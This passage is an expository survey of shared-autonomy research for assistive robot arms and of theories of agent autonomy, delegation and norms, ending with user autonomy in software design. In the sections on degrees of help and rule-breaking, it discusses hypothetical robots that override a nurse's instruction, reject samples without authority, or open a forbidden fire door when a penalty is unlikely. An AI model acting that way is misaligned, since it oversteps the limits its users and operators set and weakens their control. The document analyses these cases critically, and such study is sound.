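| 0.5 | 2.0 cm/s left | 1.0 cm/s right | 3 cm/s |
| 0.8 | 2.6 cm/s left | 2.2 cm/s right | 12 cm/s |

More help brings the hand closer to the ideal path if the machine's inference is correct. If the inference is wrong, the hand moves right despite the person's leftward push once *a* is above 0.25, and the push needed to prevent this grows steeply with *a*. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that blending can't trap the robot in one place whatever the user does, except in contrived cases such as a machine that always exactly cancels the user's command. But the user may not be able to push hard enough to get the robot moving again.

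Most designers let *a* rise with the system's confidence. One simple measure of confidence is 1 − *d*/*D*, where *d* is the distance to the inferred goal and *D* is a distance beyond which confidence is zero. Dragan and Srinivasa call assistance timid if *a* stays small even at high confidence, and aggressive if it becomes large even at low confidence. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) notes that it is hard to find a rule that is neither timid nor aggressive, partly because confidence estimates are noisy. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for correcting a robot while it learns a task, also gives the person more control when the two commands diverge or when the person pushes hard. This should help when the machine's inference is wrong, because a person resisting the machine produces both signals.

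Dragan and Srinivasa compared timid and aggressive assistance with eight students, who moved a robot's arm by moving their own in front of a tracking system. Timid assistance increased with confidence in the predicted target, up to a ceiling, while aggressive assistance took full control once confidence passed a threshold. In half of the tasks, the researchers gave the robot the correct target object. In the other half, its target was the wrong object until the person's arm position came closer to the right one.

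The average task took about 28 seconds. Wrong inferences added 30.1 seconds, objects that were hard to reach added 22.9, and aggressive help added 19.4. The last figure reflects the fact that the system was wrong half the time in this experiment. When the object was hard to reach and the inference was correct, all eight people were faster with aggressive help. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help is faster overall if the system is wrong in less than 16% of cases. That threshold is only a rough guide, because the experiment had eight people and one easily corrected kind of mistake, and it would be lower where mistakes were more serious.

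People mostly preferred whichever mode was faster for the task. On easy tasks where the robot's inference was correct, opinions were split. Some preferred timid help, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's movements under aggressive help without realising they weren't in control at all.

These results may explain why two earlier studies that Dragan and Srinivasa discuss conflict. Erkang You and Kris Hauser found that people preferred the most autonomous mode, while Dae-Jin Kim and others found that people preferred manual control. The first study used a difficult planning problem that the software solved much faster, and the second used ordinary grasping, which took about the same time in both modes.

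### Helping before the goal is clear

A system that blends according to its confidence in a single goal gives no help while that confidence is zero. This wastes time if all the likely goals are in roughly the same direction. Javdani and colleagues instead choose the movement *m* with the lowest expected cost over every goal that is still possible:

$$\text{expected cost}(m) = \sum_g P(g)\, Q_g(m)$$

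*Q<sub>g</sub>(m)* is the cost of making that movement now and then continuing to *g* in the best way. They also penalize departing from the person's command.

Before the person touches the joystick, the blue and red cups each have a 0.5 probability of being the goal. If the cost for each cup is the squared difference from the best movement toward it, the movement with the lowest expected cost is the average of the two best movements, weighted by probability. The leftward and rightward parts cancel, so the hand moves straight ahead at 4 cm/s, which brings it closer to both cups. If the person then pushes left and the probability of the blue cup rises to 0.75, the hand also moves left at 1.5 cm/s. When the hand is directly between the cups, no movement helps with both, so the hand follows the person's command. From there, help increases with confidence, much as it does in blending.

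The full method averages costs instead of commands, which matters if there is an obstacle. If a vase stood between the cups, the average of a path to its left and a path to its right would hit the vase. The movement with the lowest expected cost would go around it, provided the costs included collisions.

The name "hindsight optimization" refers to calculating each movement as if the person's true goal will become known right after it. This shortcut makes the calculation fast enough to react to a joystick. It also means that the robot never moves just to test what the person wants, which Javdani and colleagues consider an advantage because people would probably find such tests frustrating.

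They compared their method with blending in a study of ten people, all experienced in robotics but new to the system. Each person used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. People were significantly faster with the new method and used significantly less joystick input. Yet their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the new method). Asked how much they would like to use each system, they gave blending 4.9 out of 7 and the new method 4.1. Neither difference in preference was statistically significant. Participants also agreed more strongly that they felt in control with blending.

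*Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) describes blending as a parallel arrangement and policy shaping as a series one. Blending adds the person's command to the machine's. In policy shaping, the person's command is an input to the machine's calculation, and only the result moves the robot. If the person pushes the joystick left and the robot moves straight ahead, they may reasonably feel that the joystick has stopped working.

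### Learning to assist from rewards and examples

All of these methods need a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used neither. They trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The network took in the state of the surroundings and the user's input, and learned the value of each action from the reward for doing the task well. It had to follow the user's commands closely enough for the user to see their effect, but depart from poor ones.

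Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, trained software to change a person's commands as little as possible while satisfying constraints that apply whatever the person's goal, such as not crashing. The software significantly improved performance with a simulated moon lander and a simulated quadrotor drone, although it had no other information about where the pilot wanted to go.

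*To the Noise and Back* (2023) applied diffusion models, which produce realistic examples by removing noise step by step, to shared autonomy. *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024) explains the method. A software copilot first learns from expert demonstrations. It then adds noise to the human pilot's command and removes it, which shifts the command toward something an expert might have done. The command stays the same if the copilot adds no noise, but little of it remains if the copilot adds a lot.

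The amount of noise therefore controls how much the machine changes the user's input, as *a* does in the blending rule. Learning removed the need for a list of goals, but people still have to choose this level of assistance. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) notes that earlier learned methods, including the one by Reddy and colleagues, also have a setting that trades assistance against the user's autonomy, and that researchers tune it by experiment.

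Brain-computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into commands, are an obvious use for shared autonomy because their signals are noisy and carry little information at a time. In 2017, Katharina Muelling and colleagues combined such an interface with an assisted robot arm, using a known set of goals. Researchers are now applying learned assistance to cursors and robot arms that people control with signals from their bodies.

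### Robot arms that use language models

Learned copilots can improve individual movements, but they don't work out what task the person is trying to do. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a large language model to propose goals as the scene changes. If the person has just opened an oven, the model might propose putting food in it. The model makes many proposals in parallel, and goals that come up more often get a higher starting probability. The system stops considering new proposals when at most 5% of the proposals so far are for goals that have come up only once.

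The system then updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule. It computes a movement for each goal and measures how well the direction matches the person's, using the cosine of the angle between them. It multiplies each goal's probability by *e*<sup>β(cosine + 1)</sup>, then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 1. In the two-cup example, the person's slightly leftward push has a cosine of 0.92 with the movement toward the blue cup and 0.63 with the movement toward the red one. If β is 2, the blue cup's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.64 after one update and 0.85 after three. If the person's movement points away from every proposed goal, the system gives no help.

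Fu and colleagues' system starts helping only when a goal's probability exceeds 0.8, and even then *a* is just 0.1. As the table of blended commands shows, a person can easily overrule help that weak. Only the person opens and closes the gripper.

Twelve people compared Fu and colleagues' method with unassisted teleoperation and two recent alternatives, CASPER and SAPS. CASPER infers what the person wants and, once the person confirms, does the whole task by itself. SAPS blends the person's commands with those of a model trained on robot movements. Eleven people preferred Fu and colleagues' method, and one preferred teleoperation. Its success rates and completion times were similar to those of teleoperation, but people spent less time steering. On unfamiliar tasks, Fu and colleagues' method reached 100% success by the third attempt, while SAPS succeeded about 67% of the time. Since people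 repeated those tasks only with Fu and colleagues' method, practice may account for part of the difference.

*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the machine much more to do. The robot arm is controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken instruction into movements. The model usually interprets the instruction correctly and reaches for the right object, but it often fumbles when grasping or releasing something. The system therefore detects when the gripper is about to make or break contact and signals the user to take over with the joystick. Users can also step in at any time.

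When the user steers, the system treats the joystick command as a noisy measurement of the movement the person intends, and applies Bayes' rule to movements instead of goals. In the simplest case, the model's prediction and the error in the user's command both follow bell curves, with variances σ<sub>m</sub>² and σ<sub>u</sub>². The most probable movement is then a blend of the two commands with

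$$a = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_m^2}$$

so the machine's share is larger when the user's signal is less precise. The two methods differ when the model has several good options, such as passing a bottle on the left or on the right. Plain blending may average the user's leftward command with the model's rightward one. Bayes' rule favours the model's leftward option, because it fits what the user is doing. In a test with a grape and a drawer, Song and colleagues' method produced significantly shorter paths than plain blending.

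In the main experiment, 17 novices had seven minutes to rearrange a table to match a picture. This involved five tasks, such as opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup.

| | Model with spoken instructions only | Model and user together | Joystick only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 13.7% | 91.3% | 96.3% |
| Average time | Always ran out | 324.5 seconds | 305.9 seconds |

The combination was far better than the model alone but slightly worse than the joystick on both measures. But users had to steer or speak only 56.5% of the time, about 183 seconds, and reported significantly less mental and physical effort than with the joystick alone. People who were slow with the joystick gained the most. Users rated the combination as quicker than the joystick, although it was a little slower on average. They were more willing to use it again but trusted it less.

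### Better results, less felt control

The evidence that people will accept worse results to keep control is thin. Javdani and colleagues' study suggests that they will, but the preference it found could have been due to chance. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping* reports that users are less comfortable with policy shaping despite better performance, but it cites Javdani's work for this, so it isn't independent support. Dae-Jin Kim's participants, who had spinal cord injuries, preferred manual control, but it took them little or no extra time. Song and colleagues' users trusted the assisted arm less but were willing to use it again.

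People may also dislike the robot moving in ways they don't expect, not just having less control. One of Javdani's participants got faster with practice but complained of "feeling it has a mind of it's own", and others mentioned unexpected movements. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's movements, while one who preferred the new method let the robot do most of the work and only corrected its direction. Another disliked the new method at first but came to prefer it slightly, which suggests that a few grasps may not be enough to judge it.

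Inferring the right goal isn't enough to avoid this conflict, because the person and the machine can still disagree about how to reach it. Users told SAPS their goal aloud, but eight of the twelve people in Fu and colleagues' study still ranked it last, and users complained that it resisted their inputs.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, tested whether it helps if people can see what the robot has inferred. When two objects are close together, the shortest path toward one looks much like the shortest path toward the other. Their robot instead favours movements that would be likely if the person wanted the inferred goal *g\** and unlikely for any other goal:

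$$\text{legibility}(m) = \log P(m \mid g^*) - \log \max_{g \neq g^*} P(m \mid g)$$

The arm swings slightly wide of the wrong object to make its destination obvious. The system adds a clarity score, weighted by how much clarity matters, to a measure of progress toward the goal.

Twenty people used a simulation that paused halfway through each trial, and tried to name the goal the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they were correct in 54% of trials, barely better than guessing between two goals. They were correct in 96% with moderately legible movement and 99% with strongly legible movement, though some people found the strong version too assertive.

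Fifteen others then used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible movement, which made it easier to tell where the arm was going, took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9), but people used 27% less joystick input and rated their collaboration with the robot 8.2 out of 10, up from 5.3. The experiment didn't test what happens when the system confidently predicts the wrong box, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an assertive movement toward it might be harder to resist.

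Another response to the loss of control is to let users set how much help they get, for example by asking aloud for more or less. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, conclude that the right amount depends partly on the particular user, so a single factory setting is unlikely to suit everyone. Users can also adjust the help from moment to moment. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) limits *a* to 0.8, so that the user always has some influence, and lets the user hand over control by releasing the joystick.

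A limit of 0.8 protects some users better than others. In the example with the two cups, a person would have to push left at 12 cm/s to cancel the machine's wrong command of 3 cm/s to the right. Some of the people the arms are meant for have weak or unsteady hands and may be unable to do that. Song and colleagues' participants were all able-bodied, so their results don't show how well people with motor impairments could overrule the machine.

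Choosing a good setting also takes knowledge that a new user lacks. Strong help is useful only if the system is usually right, and people learn how often it is right by using it. They also have to notice when it is in control. Some people in Dragan and Srinivasa's study followed the robot without realising it, so they would have had no reason to reduce the help.

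## Autonomy from users, other agents and rules

An assisted robot arm takes commands only from its user, so the main question is how much the machine adds to them. A software agent often deals with more parties. An agent that buys supplies for a hospital works for a manager, bargains with the suppliers' agents, and is subject to purchasing rules that none of them wrote. It may be free of the suppliers' control but still have to do exactly what the manager says.

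Carabelea, Boissier and Florea (2004), in *Autonomy in Multi-agent Systems*, classify forms of autonomy by what the agent is independent of. They use the Vowels approach, which divides a multi-agent system into Agents, Environment, Interactions, Organisation and Users, and they define one form of autonomy for each vowel. Their general definition, as quoted by Nowostawski and Purvis (2007) in *The Concept of Autonomy in Distributed Computation and Multi-agent Systems*, is that an agent *X* is autonomous from *Y* about a matter *p* in a context *C* if *Y* doesn't impose *X*'s behaviour regarding *p* in that context. This is close to Castelfranchi's view of autonomy as a relation, but also specifies the context.

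The table gives a test for each form and applies it to a robot that makes deliveries in a hospital.

| Autonomy from | Test | The delivery robot passes if |
|---|---|---|
| The user (user autonomy) | Can it choose its actions without its user's say? | It picks its next delivery and its route without asking a nurse |
| Other agents (social autonomy) | Can it refuse a goal that another agent wants it to adopt? | It can turn down a cleaning robot's request to carry mops |
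| Norms (norm autonomy) | Can it decide not to follow a rule that it knows about? | It can choose to use a corridor that is off limits to robots |
| The environment | Can it respond to the same stimulus in different ways? | It waits at a blocked corridor or turns back, depending on how urgent the delivery is |
| Itself (self-autonomy) | Does it have more than one way of behaving to choose from? | It can deliver in order of arrival or in order of urgency |

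"User autonomy" can also mean a person's control over their own goals and decisions, which is a different subject. When applied to a machine, the term covers both running without instructions and refusing them, and a robot may be able to do only one. The definition by Carabelea and colleagues allows for this difference because the context includes whether the nurse has given an order.

Nowostawski and Purvis find words such as "impose" too vague and replace them with a condition on data. Agent *B* controls agent *A* if *B* can supply every input that *A* uses in its computation. If no single agent can do this, *A* is relatively autonomous, and if no group of agents can do it even together, *A* is absolutely autonomous. A robot is therefore autonomous from its user if the user doesn't provide all the inputs that control it. This definition is precise but far too broad, because a robot that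 obeys every order would count as autonomous from its user as long as it also used a reading from its own battery gauge. Where an agent's information comes from is relevant to control, but it doesn't settle whether the agent can refuse anything.

They also reject autonomy from the environment. In their model the environment includes every source of input and an agent is a function from inputs to outputs, so no part of the agent could be independent of the environment. They concede that the physical surroundings could be separated from users, other agents and norms, but doubt that this division holds in general. It works well enough for the delivery robot. A blocked corridor influences the robot differently from a nurse's order, and a robot that always reverses when something is in front of it differs from one that first considers what it is carrying.

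Autonomy from oneself is the oddest of the five kinds, because nobody is imposing anything. It works better as a precondition for the other four, since an agent with only one possible behaviour has no alternative to being told what to do. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, applied a similar idea in a program that travelled around a network of computers and collected the names of the people logged in. One part of the program chose between a circular tour and a jump to a random machine. A second part then decided by chance whether to keep that choice, switch to the random jump or stop the program. Sanchis included the random part to protect the agent from every recurring form of command, and it does make the program impossible to steer reliably. Unpredictability may be a sign that an agent is choosing for itself, but it isn't enough. A delivery robot that ignored one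 order in ten at random would be just as hard to steer, and few people would say it had made a decision.

### Refusing other agents

Social autonomy matters most when agents have different owners. If a supplier's agent had to accept every goal a hospital's agent proposed, it would in effect be working for the hospital. Nowostawski and Purvis describe a group of researchers who assume that the other agents in a system are autonomous, however they work internally. A designer who assumes this has to build an agent that can persuade and negotiate, because it can't count on other agents to follow its orders.

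An agent that can refuse a task needs a reason to accept it. *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015) lists four mechanisms that get agents to take on tasks: authority, payment, an exchange of favours, and a vote. Only authority gives the agent neither a say nor anything in return, and it usually covers limited matters. *Using Social Power to Enable Agents to Reason* (Carabelea, Boissier and Castelfranchi, 2005) gives the example of a football player whose coach decides which moves the player makes, but who is autonomous from the coach in choosing which foot to use.

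Their paper also shows why the ability to refuse may be worth little. Suppose agent B needs a document printed and knows that only agent A can print. A can use this need to get B to do something unrelated, such as negotiate on A's behalf in an online market. Nothing in B's program prevents it from refusing, but it would then have to go without the document.

Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that belonging to a group restricts an agent but may also increase its autonomy by giving it powers and resources. For example, a delivery robot that joins the hospital's fleet has to follow the fleet's schedule, but it may get access to the lifts and so no longer need a person to press the button.

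### Delegation and discretion

The party whose wishes matter most is usually the one the agent works for. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, call this party the client and the agent the contractor. They define delegation as including another agent's action in one's own plan. In weak delegation, the client relies on the action without requesting it. For example, a nurse who knows that the robot passes the laboratory at noon anyway might put a sample on it. In strict delegation, the contractor knows what the client wants and agrees to do it.

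A client can specify the task completely (closed delegation), hardly at all (open delegation), or anywhere in between. If a nurse tells the robot which corridors, doors and lift to use, it only has to carry out the steps. If the nurse says "get this sample to the lab by noon", the robot has to find a route and choose between alternatives. An instruction such as "take samples down when it makes sense" also leaves the robot to decide whether and when to act. Falcone and Castelfranchi call these delegated decisions the contractor's discretion, and there are more of them when the client specifies the task less exactly.

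Clients leave tasks open partly because they are busy or don't care about the details, but also because they can't foresee everything the agent will encounter. The nurse may not know that a lift broke down ten minutes ago, but the robot will find out when it gets there. A complete specification would have to cover everything that might happen on the way, and writing it could take longer than delivering the sample. Falcone and Castelfranchi conclude that delegating to an autonomous agent always leaves something open, if only because the agent has to monitor and adjust its own movements.

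The client also decides who checks the result. The nurse can check it herself, leave it to the robot, ask the laboratory to confirm, or skip the check. A contractor has more autonomy from its client when the task is more open, or when the client gives up more of the checking or more of the decisions. These can vary separately. A nurse who doesn't know the building might leave the route entirely to the robot but phone the laboratory every time to check the result.

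Falcone and Castelfranchi link these choices to trust, which they think people place in particular abilities and not in an agent as a whole. Someone who trusts the robot to find its way but not to recognise a spill should delegate navigation and keep the job of spotting spills. Falcone and Castelfranchi also mention briefly that if someone delegates parts of a plan to several contractors, and each works out its own part without seeing the others, nobody knows the whole plan.

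### Five degrees of help

A contractor with discretion can depart from what its client asked for and still be trying to help. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five degrees of this. In the table's examples, a nurse has told a robot to take a blood sample to the laboratory by the main corridor.

| Degree | What the contractor does | The delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the client asked | Takes the sample by the main corridor |
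| Overhelp | More than the client asked, without changing the plan | Also brings back the empty tubes that the ward needs |
| Critical help | Achieves the result but changes the plan | Uses a side corridor because the main one is crowded |
| Critical overhelp | Does more and changes the plan | Uses the side corridor and brings back tubes |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest that the client overlooked, and doesn't complete the task as given | Finds no name on the sample and returns it to the nurse |

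Literal help requires only that the robot understand the instruction. For critical help, it must also know which part of the instruction matters to the nurse. The nurse probably mentioned the main corridor because it is usually quickest, but perhaps a doctor was waiting there to add a second sample. For hyper-critical help, the robot needs a fairly good idea of what the nurse wants beyond this task and enough confidence to act against the instruction. If the sample is from an anonymous trial and was never supposed to have a name on it, the robot has delayed the result unnecessarily.

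Falcone and Castelfranchi call disputes of this kind collaborative conflicts, because they arise from the contractor's wish to help and not from goals of its own. They give two main causes. The contractor may harm the client's goals, either by disrupting a plan that involves other people or by misjudging what its action will achieve. It may also do something useful that it had no right to do. If a hospital wants only nurses to reject samples, for example, the robot oversteps by rejecting one, even if the laboratory would have thrown it away.

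Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most of these conflicts to end quickly, because clients generally want initiative and have allowed for it. That seems right for colleagues who have worked together for years, but less obviously so for a new machine whose users don't yet know what it will change on its own initiative. They admit that an agent that is better at solving problems obeys less quickly and passively, and that its client is more likely to get something other than what they expected.

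The contractor can reduce the risk by proposing a change instead of making it, which their account also allows. The robot could ask whether the missing name is deliberate. This works if the nurse is nearby and answers. Otherwise, the robot must decide how long to wait, as the Electric Elves assistants had to do with their users.

### Freedom over means but not ends

Even at the hyper-critical end of the table, the robot works for the nurse. The engineer Alexander Meystel uses the term "subservient autonomy" for the freedom to choose how to pursue goals that someone else sets. Falcone and Castelfranchi make finer distinctions. A contractor with executive autonomy may only carry out a plan that the client has fully specified. One with planning autonomy may choose its own plan for the client's goal, which is where subservient autonomy in any interesting sense begins. One with goal autonomy may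 have or find its own goals.

Some researchers would not call this autonomy. In the mid-1990s Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno proposed a hierarchy in which an agent is an object with goals, and an autonomous agent also has motivations from which it generates goals. The delivery robot has a goal whenever a nurse gives it one, so it is an agent but not an autonomous one. This definition fits the Greek root of the word, since a robot that only works out how to comply with other people's wishes isn't giving itself laws. It also keeps the word useful, because almost any program that searches for a route would be autonomous if freedom over means were enough.

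There are good arguments for the relational account. Luck and d'Inverno, as Sanchis points out, treat autonomy as something an agent has or lacks by itself. On the relational account, autonomy depends on who controls which matter, so the robot is autonomous from the nurse about its route even though the nurse chose the destination. People use the word this way about each other. Surgeons don't choose who needs an operation, but they could reasonably say that a hospital that dictated every incision was taking away their autonomy.

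The line between means and ends also depends on the point of view. Getting the sample to the laboratory is the robot's end, but for the nurse it is a means to a diagnosis. If the nurse told the robot to get the ward's samples analysed promptly, the robot would have to set itself the goal of delivering this one. Whenever a client states a task more broadly, the agent gets to choose goals that the client would otherwise have set. A vague enough instruction could leave a subservient agent with more to decide than an agent that chooses its own small goals.

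"Subservient autonomy" therefore seems a fair name as long as "subservient" is kept. People might expect an agent described only as "autonomous" to be able to decline its goal, and the adjective makes clear that it can't. The name is less clear about how far the service extends. A robot that serves the nurse's instructions and one that serves the nurse's interests are both subservient, but the second may bring the sample back.

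### Measuring a share of the decision

Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin proposed a way to put a number on an agent's freedom over means. They measure its share of the power to decide how to pursue a particular goal. Each party that takes part in the decision has some number of votes, and if *v<sub>i</sub>* is the number that agent *i* has, its autonomy for the goal *g* is

$$\text{autonomy}_i(g) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}$$

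Suppose a nurse, a delivery robot and a lift-control program vote on the route for a delivery. The nurse has three votes, and the robot and the lift program have two each, so the robot's autonomy is 2/7, or about 0.29. If the nurse leaves the route to the robot alone, its autonomy rises to 1, and if the nurse dictates the route, it falls to 0. The robot's autonomy can differ for each goal, so it might be 1 for choosing a route and 0 for handling medicines.

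The score is easy to calculate, and it makes the relational view of autonomy usable in a program. But a party's share of the votes can misrepresent its power. If the nurse has three votes and the robot and the lift program have two each, a majority needs four, so any two parties can outvote the third. The robot therefore has as much influence as the nurse despite its smaller score. If the nurse has four votes, the robot two and the lift program one, the robot's score is still 2/7, but the nurse has a majority alone and the robot's votes can never change the outcome. A designer who relied on the score would treat the robot as equally free in both arrangements.

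Another limitation is that the measure gives the top score to agents with very different authority over others. Sanchis summarises the four levels that Barber's group distinguishes: an agent may carry out another's orders, decide together with others, plan only its own actions, or plan for other agents as well as itself. A robot that plans its own route and a robot that also commands three others both score 1, because the measure captures how free an agent is from others in making the decision, but not how far the others have to follow it.

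The votes also don't show who supplied the facts. Barber's group recognises that someone can interfere with an agent by influencing its beliefs, without taking part in its decision. If someone falsely tells the robot that the main corridor is blocked, it will choose the side corridor and still score 1. The measure concerns how to pursue a goal, so even a perfectly subservient robot can get the maximum score.

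### Rules an agent can break

Constraints can also come from norms, not only from particular people or agents. A norm is a rule that applies to anyone in a certain role, such as "robots must not enter the operating theatres". In the football example, Carabelea and colleagues add a rule that all players wear the same kit. They treat it as a power that the team has over each player, whoever enforces it. A player has norm autonomy when it refuses, or at least can refuse, to let the team make this choice, and so chooses its own kit.

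Harko Verhagen ranks norm autonomy above the ability to choose plans and the ability to choose goals. In his account, a norm-autonomous agent uses a system of norms to judge which goals are legitimate to pursue, both its own and other agents'. If goals conflict, it can abandon one or change its norms.

Castelfranchi, Rosaria Conte and others asked how a norm comes to affect an agent's decisions. The agent must first recognise that something is a norm and not just one person's wish. It then decides whether to accept the norm, whether it applies to the situation, and whether to comply. The process can fail at any of these steps, but only some of the failures involve autonomy. A robot whose camera doesn't recognise a "no entry" sign breaks the rule without deciding to.

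Suppose a nurse orders the delivery robot to take medicine to a ward, but a closed fire door is in the way. The hospital forbids robots to open such doors. Three robots with the same wheels and map might handle this very differently.

A rule-bound robot refuses the nurse's order to open the door because its designers have blocked that action. The robot couldn't have done otherwise, so it has no norm autonomy. An observer who saw only the refusal might credit the robot with a judgement that its designers made.

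A penalty-weighing robot can open the door, and it decides whether to do so by comparing the benefit with the expected penalty. If a prompt delivery is worth 8 points and the hospital deducts 50 points from robots it catches, a 10% chance of getting caught makes the expected penalty 5 points, so the robot opens the door. At a 20% chance, the expected penalty is 10 points, so it leaves the door closed. The robot can choose whether to follow the rule, but its calculation includes only the points it would gain or lose, not the smoke.

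A rule-judging robot considers what the rule is for and whether it applies. Fire doors keep smoke and flames from spreading. If the alarm is sounding, the rule clearly applies and the robot refuses the nurse's request. If a caretaker closed the door for a test yesterday and forgot to reopen it, the robot may conclude that the rule wasn't meant for this case.

In an ordinary fire with inspectors nearby, all three robots would stay where they are. Telling them apart requires varying the danger and the penalty separately.

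| Situation | Rule-bound | Penalty-weighing | Rule-judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounding, penalty likely | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Alarm sounding, no chance of a penalty | Stays | Opens the door | Stays |
| Door left closed after a test, penalty likely | Stays | Stays | Opens the door |

The nurse's order also shows that the kinds of autonomy can conflict. The robot can't obey both its user and the hospital's rules here, so its designer has to decide which takes priority. If the rules do, the robot must be able to refuse the nurse. It then has more autonomy from its user because it has less autonomy from the rules.

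Breaking a rule is different from finding that it doesn't apply. Suppose the alarm is sounding and the medicine is for a patient who will die without it. The rule applies, and the robot has to decide whether to break it. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023) treats this as a basic tension in designing responsible agents, which have to respect the norms that apply to them but also deviate when following them blindly would lead to a worse outcome. On this view, norms are useful in human societies partly because they describe acceptable behaviour in general terms and people can depart from them.

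That is a reasonable case for giving some agents norm autonomy, but it depends on how well they judge. The rule-judging robot assumed that a silent alarm meant no fire, but alarms can fail. A hospital might accept a few late deliveries from a rule-bound robot to avoid the risk of the other robot making an exception during a fire. It could still allow exceptions to a rule such as "keep to the left in corridors", because a mistaken exception does little harm and a robot that never makes one will eventually get stuck behind a trolley.

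## The user's own autonomy: the second meaning of "user autonomy"

Carabelea and colleagues used "user autonomy" to mean a machine's freedom to act without its user's input. Researchers who study how software affects people use the same phrase to mean a person's control over their own goals and decisions. "This design increases user autonomy" could therefore describe either a delivery robot that stops taking orders from a nurse or one that leaves more decisions to the nurse.

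*AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) gives the two properties different names. Functional autonomy is the capacity to operate without outside control, which bees, buffaloes and robot vacuum cleaners have. Human autonomy is self-determination, which includes functional autonomy but also requires a person to keep some control over their impulses and judge which ends are worth pursuing.

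The two properties belong to different parties, so one can increase without reducing the other. The table shows four ways of sorting a person's email.

| | The person controls what happens to their mail | The person doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **The program acts without asking** | A filter sorts by rules that the person can see and change | A filter deletes messages by hidden rules |
| **The program waits for commands** | The person sorts messages with a few simple commands | Sorting takes long key sequences that the person can't remember |

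Someone who switches from the key sequences to the visible filter gains control of their mail, and the program becomes more independent of that person. If the vendor later withdraws the filter and leaves only the key sequences, both lose what they gained. Switching from the simple commands to the hidden filter is a trade-off, because the program becomes more independent but the person loses control of their mail.

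Scales of machine autonomy can't show the difference between the columns. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A person can be an observer of either filter, but only the visible filter lets them find out why a message disappeared.

### Control over goals, not over every detail

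The computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum did much of the early work on this second meaning. *User Autonomy*, the call for a workshop they organised in 1996, describes a colleague, "Jim", who had video-conferencing equipment installed in his office. After his first call he realised that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch, so he couldn't tell whether someone was still watching or listening. He taped an index card over the lens as a flap and sewed a felt bag for the microphone. Jim had lost control over who could see into his office, even though the equipment made no decisions of its own.

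A year later, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1997) proposed in *Software Agents and User Autonomy* judging software agents partly by their effect on user autonomy. Other researchers already judged them by competence, completeness, correctness, efficiency, reliability and trust. A mail filter could do well on all six criteria and still do poorly on user autonomy. If it reliably deletes everything its designers consider junk, it is correct by their standard, but the user may have wanted some of those messages.

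Friedman's (1998) report on the workshop, also titled *User Autonomy*, defines autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. An autonomous person sets goals and decides how to reach them, but may still discover a goal by using the technology or take one from the people around them. The organisers identified four features of a computer system that affect a user's autonomy.

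| Feature | How it can undermine the user's autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system can't do what the user wants | A workstation has no simple switch for its microphone |
| Complexity | It can, but the user can't manage it | A simple result takes a long series of commands |
| Knowledge | It doesn't reveal how it works | A news filter hides why it left out a story |
| Misrepresentation | The user gets false information about it | The packaging promises something the software can't do |

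A designer who fixes one of these problems may make another worse, because new capabilities usually add complexity. Friedman mainly advises starting people with a small but powerful set of functions and hiding the rest until they need it. Some agents of the time explained a recommendation by showing another situation in which they had recommended the same thing. Friedman objects that this leaves the underlying rules hidden, so users still can't check whether the agent is following their goals.

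On this definition, a person can be autonomous without controlling every part of a machine. Someone who writes a letter on a computer wants to choose the words and the recipient, but loses no autonomy if the program automatically determines where the file is stored. Friedman adds that pursuing a high-level goal can mean constraining lower-level desires. For example, a standard interface prevents people from arranging everything to their taste, but they don't have to relearn it on each machine, which may give them more control overall.

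Small decisions can matter too. A microphone switch is a tiny part of a video-conferencing system, but Jim's privacy depended on it. A detail is worth controlling when one of the person's goals depends on it, and which details those are can change. Bay-Wei Chang, a workshop participant, described Macintosh installers that put new files where they were needed without involving the user. Few people cared where the files went until an installation caused trouble and they couldn't undo it.

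People also differ in how much control they want. The makers of a 3D animation package placed few constraints on its users, which made it fast and flexible but prone to crashes. Some animators accepted the crashes to keep that control, while others would have given up some control for reliability, so no single version could have given both groups the most autonomy.

Friedman accepts that designers must sometimes limit user autonomy, particularly for safety. The limits may protect against malicious users or well-meaning ones with poor judgement. In one of the workshop's cases, a training program let students work out different ways to start a ship's steam plant. The students who explored the alternatives understood the plant well, but the client, the US Navy, wanted everyone to learn one procedure. Crews rotate, novices get confused, and people under stress are more likely to complete a fixed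 sequence. But a technician who knows only that sequence may be stuck when a part breaks.

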